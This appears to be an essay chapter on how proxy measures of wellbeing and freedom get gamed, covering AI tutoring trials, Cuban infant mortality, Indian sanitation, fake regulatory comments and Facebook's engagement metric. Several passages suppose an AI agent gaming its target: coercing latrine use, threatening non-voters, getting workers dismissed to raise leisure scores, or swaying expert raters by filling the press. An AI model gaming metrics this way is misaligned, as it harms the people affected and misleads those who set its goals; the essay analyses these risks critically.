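Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when pupils can get help from a chatbot in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (published in PNAS in 2025). The experiment involved nearly a thousand pupils in grades nine to eleven at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In four ninety-minute sessions, the pupils reviewed mathematics already covered in class. Each session began with practice problems, for which everyone could use notes and the textbook, and ended with an exam that everyone took without help.

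The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three groups for practice. The first group could use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. The second used a version with instructions to give hints but not answers, written with input from teachers. The third had no AI.

Practice grades were 48 percent higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127 percent higher with the hint-giving version. On the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had one, while pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the group without AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert the 17 percent loss to 0.19 standard deviations, or roughly five points on a hundred-point exam.

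The unaided exam showed that the pupils lacked skill, which they would not have reported if asked. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils often asked the ordinary chatbot for solutions and copied them, but did not think they had learned any less. A company that chose between the two chatbots by practice grades would have correctly picked the hint-giving one, which did less harm. But it would also have wrongly concluded that either chatbot was far better than none, when neither raised exam scores.

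The experiment doesn't prove that copying caused the loss, though copying is the obvious explanation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that researchers in such trials randomly assign tools, not ways of thinking, and observe only part of what students do with the tools.

### Larger studies and contrary results

A much larger study has since found the same split between assisted and unassisted scores. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county for up to thirty months, during which about 80 percent of them started using AI tools they chose themselves. Six months after a pupil started, homework scores were 18 percent higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. Losses on the entrance exams for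 high school and college reached a similar size after about two years.

These pupils chose when to start using AI. Strömberg and colleagues have to assume that they would otherwise have progressed like classmates who never used it. That assumption would fail for a pupil who turned to a chatbot because she was losing interest in school. The differences among AI users are more persuasive than the overall figure. The losses were concentrated among the users, about four in five, who finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without AI. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. Homework time, which the school's software already recorded, would therefore have been a useful warning sign.

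*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used data from ALEKS, an American mathematics platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a problem that requires them to manipulate a graph on the screen is much harder to hand over. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. On test questions that the software had assigned at random, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25 percent under supervision and rose by 85 percent without it.

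A college that relied on unsupervised tests would have seen scores rise on the same problems that students were getting worse at solving. The supervised estimate is imprecise because it comes from only about 6,700 answers, and the plausible range is a fall of 2 to 44 percent. But a change in the curriculum or a weaker generation of students would not easily explain why the two results moved in opposite directions, since either should have affected both kinds of test.

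Other experiments found that AI helped students learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of them could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance.

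The effect seemed to depend on how students used the chatbot. Most users asked it only to explain things. About 9 percent had it do the work for them, and their essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. When they wrote again a week later without help, their advantage was gone. Given the size of the experiment, this group probably had fewer than ten students, so the contrast is only suggestive.

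Contractor and Reyes also collected 24 estimates from fourteen earlier randomized trials in which students took the tests without AI. On average, access to AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations. The result for the ordinary chatbot in Turkey is the lowest of the 24, so it is a poor guide to AI's effect on learning in general. The trials are also an imperfect guide, because many of them used specially designed tutors or kept students in a room for a fixed time, whereas a student at home can use the same chatbot to finish early. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, both groups spent about the same time studying.

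Schools can also arrange lessons so that scores and skill rise together. In the Sierra Leone trial, Google and Fab AI asked teachers in half of 48 mathematics classes to use a guided version of Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The software's messages were mostly questions, and only about 2 percent gave a direct solution. An outside company wrote and ran the tests, and the classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others. Google was evaluating its own product, but it had registered its analysis plan in advance. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most, so an average could overstate the weakest pupils' gains.

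In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further and let an algorithm choose what students practised. In a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei, every student had a chatbot that held back answers until the student had made an effort. For half of them, the algorithm set the difficulty of each problem to raise its own estimate of how much the student knew. That estimate is a proxy, but a richer one than the number of correct answers, because it took account of serious attempts and the quality of the student's questions. Students whose problems the algorithm chose scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others on a written exam taken without AI. Since everyone had the chatbot, the trial shows only the value of the algorithm.

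Two other recent studies give mixed support. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) found that students who got AI earlier in a course on mathematical proof earned higher homework scores but did no better on the next exam.

### Infant mortality in Cuba

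Exams can reveal a lack of skill because students have to perform alone. Health statistics pose a further problem because a person's recorded health, and even her actual health, can improve through something done to her against her will.

Cuba has long reported one of the lowest infant mortality rates in Latin America. In *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity*, Berdine, Geloso and Powell (2018) argue that the government's targets are partly responsible for the low figure. Doctors face penalties for missing these targets, and they can lower the rate in two ways that don't save any babies.

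One way to lower reported infant mortality is to reclassify deaths. Infant mortality counts babies who are born alive and die before their first birthday, so it excludes fetuses that die late in pregnancy. If a doctor records a death shortly after birth as a late fetal death, the rate falls. Berdine and colleagues cite a study that found between 1.04 and 3.03 late fetal deaths for every death in the first week of life in countries with available data, compared with about six in Cuba. Applying the other countries' ratios, they estimate that Cuba's true infant mortality was between 7.45 and 11.16 per 1,000 births, while the government reported 5.79. In an article for the American Institute for Economic Research, Geloso estimates that the reclassification added between 0.22 and 0.55 years to men's reported life expectancy, and notes that demographers saw similar reclassification in the Soviet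 Union in the 1970s.

Perinatal mortality would be immune to this misclassification because it counts late fetal deaths and first-week deaths together. If a hospital has eight late fetal deaths and four first-week deaths, and its doctors record two of the four as fetal, the ratio of late fetal to first-week deaths rises from 2 to 5, but the total is still twelve.

Reclassification is a kind of false record, like the inflated vaccination counts in Africa. Abortion is a harder case because the statistics can be accurate. Geloso writes that Cuban doctors press women with risky pregnancies to have abortions, and sometimes perform them without consent. *CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries*, a review of screening for heart defects, reports that over 99 percent of pregnant women in Cuba have a scan of the fetal heart, and that many pregnancies end in abortion when the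 scan shows a serious defect. Infant mortality falls by the same amount whether the woman decides or a doctor with a target decides for her, but the scan gives her more freedom only if she wants the information and makes her own decision, and she loses some freedom if the doctor makes it.

Consent is the missing part of capability here, and researchers can't tell from death counts whether women gave it. They would have to interview women confidentially, without their doctors or the health ministry seeing the answers. Berdine and colleagues had no such survey. They calculate how much life expectancy would fall if 5 percent of abortions were pressured, but they assumed the 5 percent.

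Their critics can accept that both practices occur. *The virtues of repression*, a reply, argues that Cuban health indicators remain excellent by world standards even after the proposed corrections, and that the government has delivered health care and education while violating political and civil rights. The arithmetic supports the first point. In a country with Benin's figures, half a year of life expectancy adds about 0.002 to the HDI, so reclassification on this scale could not turn a poor record into a good one.

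Cuba's recorded infant mortality has since risen from 4.0 to 9.9 per 1,000 births, according to Escobedo, de Armas and colleagues (2026), who link the increase to American sanctions in *Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba*. Whatever the cause, the increase suggests that doctors could not keep the rate down by paperwork alone once conditions got worse. It also makes it likely that much of the earlier achievement was real.

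That achievement took resources from other uses. Berdine and colleagues, quoted on the website Econlib, note that Cuba devoted 11.1 percent of its national income to health care, and that central planners can push more resources into one sector than people would choose. The planner that Engineer and colleagues describe makes the same choice when it holds consumption at the minimum.

Some proposed replacements for the HDI would strengthen the incentive to hide infant deaths. *A Simple Measure of Human Development* (Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov, 2018) suggests using the geometric mean of people's ages at death, partly because mortality data contain fewer errors than income or schooling data. A geometric mean is very sensitive to small values. If one baby in 1,000 died at about five weeks old and everyone else lived to 80, hiding that death would raise ordinary life expectancy by 0.08 years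 but the proposed measure by about 0.5 years. This sensitivity is meant to reward countries for saving children, but it rewards them just as much for reclassifying infant deaths.

### Paying for births in Indian health facilities

In 2005 India's government began Janani Suraksha Yojana, a scheme that pays women to give birth in a health facility. In the poorer states, a rural mother received 1,400 rupees, and the village health worker who brought her in was also paid. Between the national health surveys of 2005–06 and 2019–21, the share of births in facilities rose from 39 to 89 percent. The increase also improves India's national MPI score, which counts whether births have trained help.

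Newborn deaths fell from 39 to 25 per 1,000 births over the same period, but they had been falling before the scheme, and researchers disagree about how much it contributed. *India's Janani Suraksha Yojana* (Lim, Dandona and colleagues, 2010) compared mothers who received the payment with similar mothers who did not, and found about two fewer newborn deaths per 1,000 births among those who received it. Its comparison of districts over time showed no clear effect on deaths. The district comparison deserves more weight, because women who manage to reach a clinic and claim a payment may differ from their neighbours in ways a survey doesn't record.

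Powell-Jackson, Mazumdar and Mills (2015), in *Financial Incentives in Health*, also compared districts as the scheme spread. They found that more women used maternity services, especially poorer and less educated women, but they found no strong evidence that fewer newborns died. Randive, Diwan and De Costa (2013) studied nine of the poorer states, where the share of births in health facilities rose from 20 to 49 percent in five years. They found no significant link between a district's share of facility births and its rate of maternal deaths.

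A clinic expands what a woman can do only if its staff can treat her when something goes wrong, and a payment for arriving gives them no reason to learn how. Observers in the delivery room would have noticed the poor quality of care. In a later trial in Uttar Pradesh, Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) had observers watch births in health facilities. Without extra support, birth attendants carried out only about 42 percent of the essential practices on a list that included washing their hands.

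The checklist was also an incomplete proxy. Coaching raised the share of listed practices that staff completed to 73 percent after two months, but serious complications and deaths were as common in the coached facilities as in the others. Better habits may not be enough in a clinic that lacks surgeons, blood or a quick way to transfer a patient. An AI agent that switched from maximizing facility births to maximizing checklist scores would have pursued a better indicator, but it might not have saved any lives.

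### Latrines in rural India

In October 2014 the Indian government launched the Swachh Bharat Mission, a campaign to end open defecation within five years. Officials tracked latrine construction village by village, and the campaign built about 100 million. The MPI's sanitation indicator also records toilet ownership, regardless of use.

*Changes in Open Defecation in Rural North India* (Gupta, Khalid and colleagues, 2019) compares surveys of the same households in four states from 2014 and late 2018. Latrine ownership rose from 37 to 71 percent of households, and the share of people who defecated in the open fell from about 70 to 44 percent. But 23 percent of people in households with a latrine still defecated in the open, the same share as before the campaign, so the campaign had supplied latrines without making their owners any more likely to use them.

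The government's survey for 2018–19 reported that more than 96 percent of rural people with access to a toilet used it. The way interviewers asked about toilet use probably explains part of the discrepancy. Vyas, Srivastav and colleagues (2019) asked some households a single question about the whole family and others a separate question about each member. The separate questions revealed about 20 percentage points more open defecation. Adding one line to the questionnaire would therefore have shown much of the gap between toilet ownership and use.

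Owning a latrine may be closer to capability than using one, because a man who owns a good latrine and prefers the fields has a choice, like the person who fasts. But some latrines were badly built or had small pits that families were afraid of filling, so owning one did not always provide a real option. Governments also have good reason to care about use, because open defecation spreads disease to neighbours' children, whose freedom to grow up healthy depends on what other people do.

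A government can raise both ownership and use through coercion. In Gupta and colleagues' survey, 56 percent of respondents knew of coercion in their village. Officials had stopped people on their way to the fields, or threatened them with fines or the loss of benefits such as subsidized food. About 12 percent said it had happened to their own household, and families from the lowest castes and from tribal groups were more likely to report it. Gupta and colleagues had asked about threats directly, and neither the construction records nor a question about use would have revealed them.

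An agent told to maximize latrine ownership could build latrines that nobody wants. If it were told to maximize latrine use, it would have a stronger incentive to threaten people, because building latrines alone had not changed their owners' habits. Measuring use instead of ownership keeps the agent from scoring well with unused latrines, but it increases the risk of coercion unless someone also asks people whether they had a choice.

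Indonesia's campaign against stunting, in which children are too short for their age because of poor nutrition and repeated illness, is a more encouraging case. The World Bank reports that stunting fell from 37 percent to under 20 percent between 2018 and 2024. The fall followed more than a decade of investment in sanitation, health services for mothers and children, nutrition advice, preschools and social protection. The Bank does not estimate how much each contributed. But a child's height depends on her diet and how often she has been ill, so the government could not have lowered the true rate just by building latrines or enrolling mothers in a programme. As with early death, hardly anyone chooses stunting, so the functioning is good evidence of the capability.

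## Counting political participation and free time

Hardly anyone chooses to be stunted, but people often choose not to vote or to work sixty hours a week. One woman may not vote because she would be happy with either candidate, and another because she knows the result is fixed. A man may work late because he loves his job or because he can't otherwise pay the rent. Having the choice is most of what matters in participation and free time, so counts of votes and hours can be misleading even when nobody has falsified them.

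### Turnout and women's seats

Soviet officials reported 99.99 percent turnout in the country's 1984 election. The ballot offered one approved candidate for each seat, so voters had no influence over who governed them. Australia fines citizens who don't vote, and turnout there is usually about 90 percent. Australians regularly vote governments out, but by turnout alone they would appear to have less political freedom than Soviet citizens had.

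An optimizer told to raise turnout could open more polling stations or threaten people who stay at home. Both would raise turnout, but threats take away the freedom to abstain.

The share of parliamentary seats held by women has a similar weakness. UNDP uses it in its Gender Inequality Index, and a government can raise it by law. *How Autocrats Weaponize Women's Rights* (Elin Bjarnegård and Pär Zetterberg, 2022) describes "genderwashing", in which autocrats take credit for advances in gender equality to draw attention away from rigged elections and human rights abuses. Quotas for women suit this purpose because foreign donors and journalists can easily see them. Rwanda reserves 30 percent of parliamentary seats for women, and since 2013 women have held more than 60 percent of the lower house. In 2024 its president, Paul Kagame, won another term with 99 percent of the vote.

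A quota that an autocrat adopts for his reputation can still do some good, since women in parliament may win laws that men had not taken up. The number of seats women hold is fair evidence that women can hold office, but much weaker evidence that they, or the women who voted for them, can change what the government does.

### Comments in other people's names

US federal agencies generally have to invite public comments before they adopt a regulation. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission did so for its repeal of net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received a record of more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

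The FCC received fake comments both for and against repealing net neutrality. The Republic's *NY AG* reports that an industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million fake comments for the repeal, or about 50 cents each. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million against it. Together, the two operations produced roughly four fake comments for every genuine one. According to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, the Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, but criticized them for ignoring warning signs. Three marketing firms that had supplied the comments agreed to pay $4.4 million.

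Until recently, people could raise the comment count without writing the additional comments. The form on regulations.gov, the federal comment website, asked how many people an attached file represented and accepted any number up to 999,999. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grant rules, when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question in September 2026.

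Newer cases have raised the suspicion that AI writes the comments. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have gradually shifted sales from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. The comments came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the regulator's staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed their letters, and three said they knew nothing about them. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written.

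Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. It is also uncertain whether the comments decided the vote. The consultant who hired CiviClick said they did, but he said so in a sponsored article and had an obvious interest in taking credit. The local gas utility had also been lobbying mayors. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate (CleanTechnica, 2026).

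It is also disputed whether AI wrote these comments. Government Technology carried a report that an AI-powered platform had generated them, but CiviClick's founder told Takemura that the company did not use its AI tools in this campaign. In a similar recent case in the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had never sent the comments against air quality rules that carried their names. The firm behind that campaign also advertises AI. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) describes Bloomberg's examination of nearly 12,000 comments supporting a new rule on retirement savings, some in the names of dead people. These cases are all good evidence that comments were submitted without consent, but none of them establishes that a language model wrote the text.

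There is better evidence that AI-written submissions are reaching governments in general. *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that US agencies are flooded with AI-generated answers when they ask companies what products are available. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built from federal rulemaking, notes that comment campaigns increasingly vary their wording, sometimes by having language models rewrite it. MinHash, a standard technique for finding nearly identical texts, misses these variations. Identical wording used to be one of the easiest ways to spot an organized campaign. *DOCKET* treats reliable detection of AI rewrites as an unsolved problem.

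Detecting AI-written comments would not be enough anyway. Someone who writes poorly may ask a chatbot to put her objection into clear English, which makes her more able to take part. A comment that a company sends in her name without asking her makes her less able to. The same language model might write both comments, and each would add one to the count.

### What measures of influence add

Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law does not require agencies to consider the number of comments, only the substance of the arguments. A high total can even hide the few comments that would improve a rule.

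Measuring influence requires comparing what people asked for with what the government then did. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) audits the US Environmental Protection Agency's responsiveness this way, at the level of individual obligations in its rules. Submitting many copied comments would not by itself improve such a measure. But a match between a comment and a rule change doesn't prove that the comment caused the change. An agency that wanted to look responsive could put a harsh requirement in its draft that it already planned to drop.

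For elections, the usual addition is contestation, meaning real competition for power. Tatu Vanhanen (2000), in *A New Dataset for Measuring Democracy*, multiplies it by turnout:

index = (percentage of the population that voted × percentage of votes that went to parties other than the largest) ÷ 100

If 60 percent of the population votes and a single party gets every vote, the index is 60 × 0 ÷ 100 = 0, despite the high turnout. If 45 percent votes and the largest party gets 40 percent, the index is 45 × 60 ÷ 100 = 27. Anyone can calculate this from published results, but a dictator can also manipulate it. If the ruler in the first example sets up a loyal "opposition" party and awards it 35 percent of the vote, the index rises from 0 to 21 even though voters have gained nothing.

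Judging whether an opposition party is really independent requires knowledge of the country, so Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks country experts this and many other questions. It usually seeks at least five experts for each country and question, and combines their ratings using a statistical model that adjusts for how strictly each expert judges.

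Expert ratings also have problems. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) found that objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little global decline in democracy over the previous decade, although expert ratings had fallen. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers answered that objective indicators miss subtler damage, such as pressure on judges and journalists. Both explanations could be partly right. An AI system would find it harder to fool five experts than to game a formula, but it could try to raise their ratings by influencing what they read, for example by filling the local press with reports of lively debate.

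Citizens can also rate their own freedom. *GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023) describes Bhutan's Gross National Happiness (GNH) index, for which people report whether they have seven rights, including the right to vote and to join the party of their choice. The index also has a political participation indicator, which people satisfy if they plan to vote in the next election and attended at least one community meeting in the past year. Someone who sat silently through the meeting counts the same as someone who changed the decision. The participation indicator has four times the weight of the one on rights. Answers about rights may be fairly candid in Bhutan, which holds contested elections, but people in a police state could be afraid to say they lack a right.

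### Spare time and discretionary time

Time-use surveys record how many hours people spend on each activity, and researchers usually treat what is left after work and bodily care as free. Rice, Goodin and Parpo (2006), in *The Temporal Welfare State*, call this spare time:

spare time = 168 − hours actually spent on paid work, housework and personal care

A week has 168 hours. Housework here includes childcare, and personal care includes sleeping, eating and washing. Rice and colleagues object that spare time treats every hour of work as if the person had no choice about it. They compare this to calling a millionaire poor because she has spent all her money on mansions. Their alternative, which Goodin, Mahmud Rice and colleagues (2008), in *Discretionary Time*, present as a new measure of freedom, subtracts only the hours a person needs to spend:

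discretionary time = 168 − hours strictly necessary for paid work, housework and personal care

Necessary paid work is the time a person must work at their own wage to bring the household up to the poverty line, which is half the country's median income after adjusting for household size. The calculation allows for benefits and other unearned income, childcare costs and travel to work. Necessary housework is half the median for similar households, split between the adults in proportion to the housework they actually do. For personal care, Rice and colleagues use 80 percent of the median. The median was about 70 hours a week in the countries they studied, and half of that would leave only five hours a day for sleeping, eating and washing.

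Suppose two people live alone and have no income except wages. A consultant earns $60 an hour and chooses to work 60 hours a week. A cleaner who earned $10 an hour has lost her job. The poverty line is $300 a week, and the median time people living alone spend on housework is 16 hours a week. For simplicity, the example leaves out taxes and travel.

| Hours per week | Consultant | Cleaner without a job |
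|---|---|---|
| Actual paid work | 60 | 0 |
| Actual housework | 10 | 20 |
| Actual personal care | 60 | 70 |
| Spare time | 38 | 78 |
| Necessary paid work | 5 | 30 |
| Necessary housework | 8 | 8 |
| Necessary personal care | 56 | 56 |
| Discretionary time | 99 | 74 |

The cleaner has twice as much spare time as the consultant but 25 fewer hours of discretionary time, because she would need to work 30 hours to escape poverty and the consultant needs to work only five.

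The cleaner currently has no wage, so the table assumes her old one, which means that losing her job did not change her discretionary time. If the only work she can find pays $5 an hour, she needs to work 60 hours and has 44 discretionary hours. A benefit of $200 a week would leave her only $100 to earn, and at her old wage she would have 94 discretionary hours. With a benefit of $300 she would have 104, more than the consultant. This is a reasonable result for control over time, but it does not reflect that nobody will hire her.

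Rice and colleagues avoid the problem by studying only households in which someone earns. Comparing parents with other people shows how much the choice of measure matters in real data. In Australia in the early 1990s, lone mothers and childless women in two-earner couples both had around 30 hours of spare time a week, but the lone mothers had about 60 hours of discretionary time and the childless women had 87. *Freeing Up Time* (Goodin, 2017) reports that single parents have 51 discretionary hours in the United States and 70 in Sweden, while childless two-earner couples have 94 in the United States and 95 in Sweden. Swedish policy probably explains some of the difference between single parents in the two countries, though a comparison of two countries can't establish how much.

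The philosopher Julie Rose thinks the definition of necessity is too crude. In *Justice and the Resource of Time* (Rose, 2017), she argues that a median reflects what people do, which social pressure can push above or below what they need. She would let experts or a democratic decision correct it and take more account of circumstances such as disability. Goodin replies that statistics for general policy should describe the general population, and that ordinary poverty lines also ignore the extra costs of disability. They do, but a man who needs two hours to wash and dress is still assigned the same necessary time as everyone else, so the measure overstates his free time.

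### Bhutan's eight-hour thresholds

The GNH index has 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains, one of which is time use. Under the index, a person has enough free time if she works no more than eight hours a day, and enough sleep if she sleeps at least eight. Work includes unpaid housework and care, so the indicator covers much of the work that women do and labour statistics leave out. Ura and colleagues say the thresholds draw partly on objective evidence, international standards and social preferences.

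Both thresholds concern what people actually do. The consultant does 70 hours of paid work and housework a week, an average of ten hours a day, so she fails. The cleaner has no job and does fewer than three hours of housework a day, so she passes. The index partly makes up for this by not requiring anyone to pass every indicator. People count as happy if they reach the threshold in 66 percent of the weighted indicators, so someone who prefers long hours can still qualify.

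Between 2015 and 2022, the share of people in Bhutan working more than eight hours a day rose from 55.6 to 59.8 percent, and the share sleeping less than eight hours rose from 26 to 31.6 percent. The overall index still rose, from 0.756 to 0.781, because other indicators improved. Employed people averaged 54.4 hours of paid work a week in the 2022 labour survey, among the longest in the world, according to Asia News Network's *Bhutan's working hours* (2025).

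An optimizer would encounter the same jump at the cutoff in this index as in the MPI, since both use Alkire and Foster's method. Each happy person adds 1 to the total, and everyone else adds her score. Work hours have a weight of 1/18. If someone with a score of 11/18 reduces her working day to eight hours, her score rises to 12/18, she counts as happy, and her contribution rises by 7/18. For someone with a score of 6/18, the same change adds 1/18. Reducing a fourteen-hour day to nine hours adds nothing, because the day is still longer than eight hours.

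### What an AI told to raise leisure could do

An AI agent with this instruction would have plenty of useful options. It could fill in people's tax forms or shorten the queues at clinics. Goodin suggests that, for time use, the electric washing machine was arguably the greatest boon to women's lives, and an agent might find the next one. But it could also raise the numbers in ways that make nobody freer:

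| Action | Spare time | Discretionary time | Bhutan's work indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get low-paid workers who live alone dismissed | Rises | Average rises if the survey covers only earners | Rises if they had worked over eight hours |
| Persuade everyone to sleep an hour less | Rises | Rises | No change, but the sleep indicator can fall |
| Record childcare as leisure | Rises | Rises | Can rise |
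| Reduce middle incomes | No direct change | Rises for people whose wages stay the same | No direct change |
| Ban overtime for people who want it | Rises | No change | Can rise |

Dismissing workers can raise the average discretionary time in Rice and colleagues' sample, because people who lose their jobs drop out of it. The cleaner and the consultant averaged 86.5 hours while both had jobs. When the cleaner loses hers, the average rises to 99 because only the consultant is still counted.

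Less sleep and lower incomes raise measured free time because necessary time is calculated from medians. If everyone sleeps an hour less a night, the median for personal care falls from 70 hours a week to 63. Necessary care falls from 56 hours to 50.4, so everyone appears to gain 5.6 hours of free time, although nobody needs less sleep. If the median income falls by a fifth, so does the poverty line, and a cleaner on $10 an hour needs to work only 24 hours to reach it instead of 30. Rose's proposal would help, because if experts fixed the necessary amounts before the agent started, the agent could not lower them by changing people's habits.

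The agent could also mislead in a more respectable way, by subsidizing childcare. Goodin warns that subsidized childcare mostly moves work from parents to paid carers, and that researchers should not mistake this change of category for a real reduction in work. Suppose three parents each save 30 hours a week because one carer looks after their children for 30 hours. A survey of parents would show a gain of 90 hours, but the net gain is only 60 because the carer worked 30. The agent could increase the gain by giving each carer ten children, and time-use measures would not capture what the children lost as a result.

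A ban on overtime shows a limit of discretionary time as a measure. The consultant would still have 99 discretionary hours, although she could no longer use them as she wanted. In the extreme case, a prisoner who receives meals and has no duties needs only the 56 hours of personal care, which leaves 112 discretionary hours, more than the consultant has. Rose discusses a milder example from the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo, in which Irma, a wealthy housewife with plenty of free time, believes she has a moral duty to spend all of it on her home and family.

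Free hours can also come at times when people can't use them. Rose describes a restaurant worker whose shifts change without notice and a shop assistant who is free only when her friends and family are working. She argues that people need free time that they can predict or control and that overlaps with other people's. An AI system that scheduled staff minute by minute could break up their free time without reducing either their spare time or their discretionary time.

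## AI systems told to raise wellbeing or human power

The agent that raises measured leisure by getting cleaners dismissed is hypothetical, but companies have already given software targets meant to represent people's wellbeing. Internal documents record what happened when Facebook did this. Some researchers now propose having AI systems maximize a score for freedom itself instead of such proxies. Their evidence comes from mathematics and very small simulations, and it already shows several ways the score could rise without making people freer.

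### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in the News Feed, the personalized stream where its users spent most of their time. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg says Facebook is changing its news feed* quotes the chief executive's reason, which was that Facebook's services should be "good for people's well-being". Zuckerberg cited research, some of it Facebook's own. According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends*, he said that using social media to connect with people one cares about correlates with long-term happiness and health, while passively reading articles or watching videos "may not be as good". He told his product teams to aim for more "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

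Facebook also had a commercial reason, which Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported from internal documents in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. The plan for the new metric dates to December 2017, according to a CNN report on the website of KVIA, a Texas television station.

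*Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family. The company foresaw one way of gaming this change. Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, wrote that goading people into commenting did not produce meaningful interaction and that Facebook would keep demoting posts that did it.

Facebook's internal formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers adjusted these points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook gave reactions, including the angry face, five times the value of a like because it took them as a sign of a stronger emotional impression. Before the multipliers, a friend's holiday photo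 with 200 likes and three significant comments would score 290, while a political insult with ten likes, 40 angry faces and 25 significant comments would score 960.

By several of Facebook's own measures, the change worked. People spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed, and in tests in August 2018 the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users told Facebook's data scientists that the quality of their feeds had gone down. Company researchers wrote in memos that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula rewarded heavily.

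Publishers and politicians noticed what the formula rewarded. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One successful post listed things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". It drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all 16,000 comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 percent to 80 percent. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that these attacks got the most engagement and "you use what works".

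This case involved two variants of Goodhart's law. The first was the causal variant. The research Zuckerberg cited concerned contact with people one cares about, but Facebook rewarded comments and reshares in general, including quarrels, and a correlation found in ordinary friendships need not hold for interactions that a ranking formula has provoked. The software could make feeds angrier just by choosing among existing posts, and Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material amplified angry voices. The second was the adversarial variant, which arose because the publishers and parties had their own reasons to write more of what the formula rewarded.

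The extent of the harm is less certain. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had an interest in the outcome, and the parties were explaining their own bad behaviour. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 percent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but this was in the fifteen months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers anyway. Facebook's spokesman answered that political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Most importantly, none of the reported research measured users' wellbeing before and after the change. The documents are good evidence that the target encouraged hostile posts and that many users thought their feeds had become worse, but they do not show whether people ended up less happy.

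The new ranking gave extra weight to posts that were predicted to collect comments and shares as people reshared them down a long chain. Early tests showed that reducing this weight for political and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea. But according to her memo, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook would therefore have rejected a change that might protect wellbeing if it materially reduced MSI, a metric the company had introduced in the name of wellbeing. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political content.

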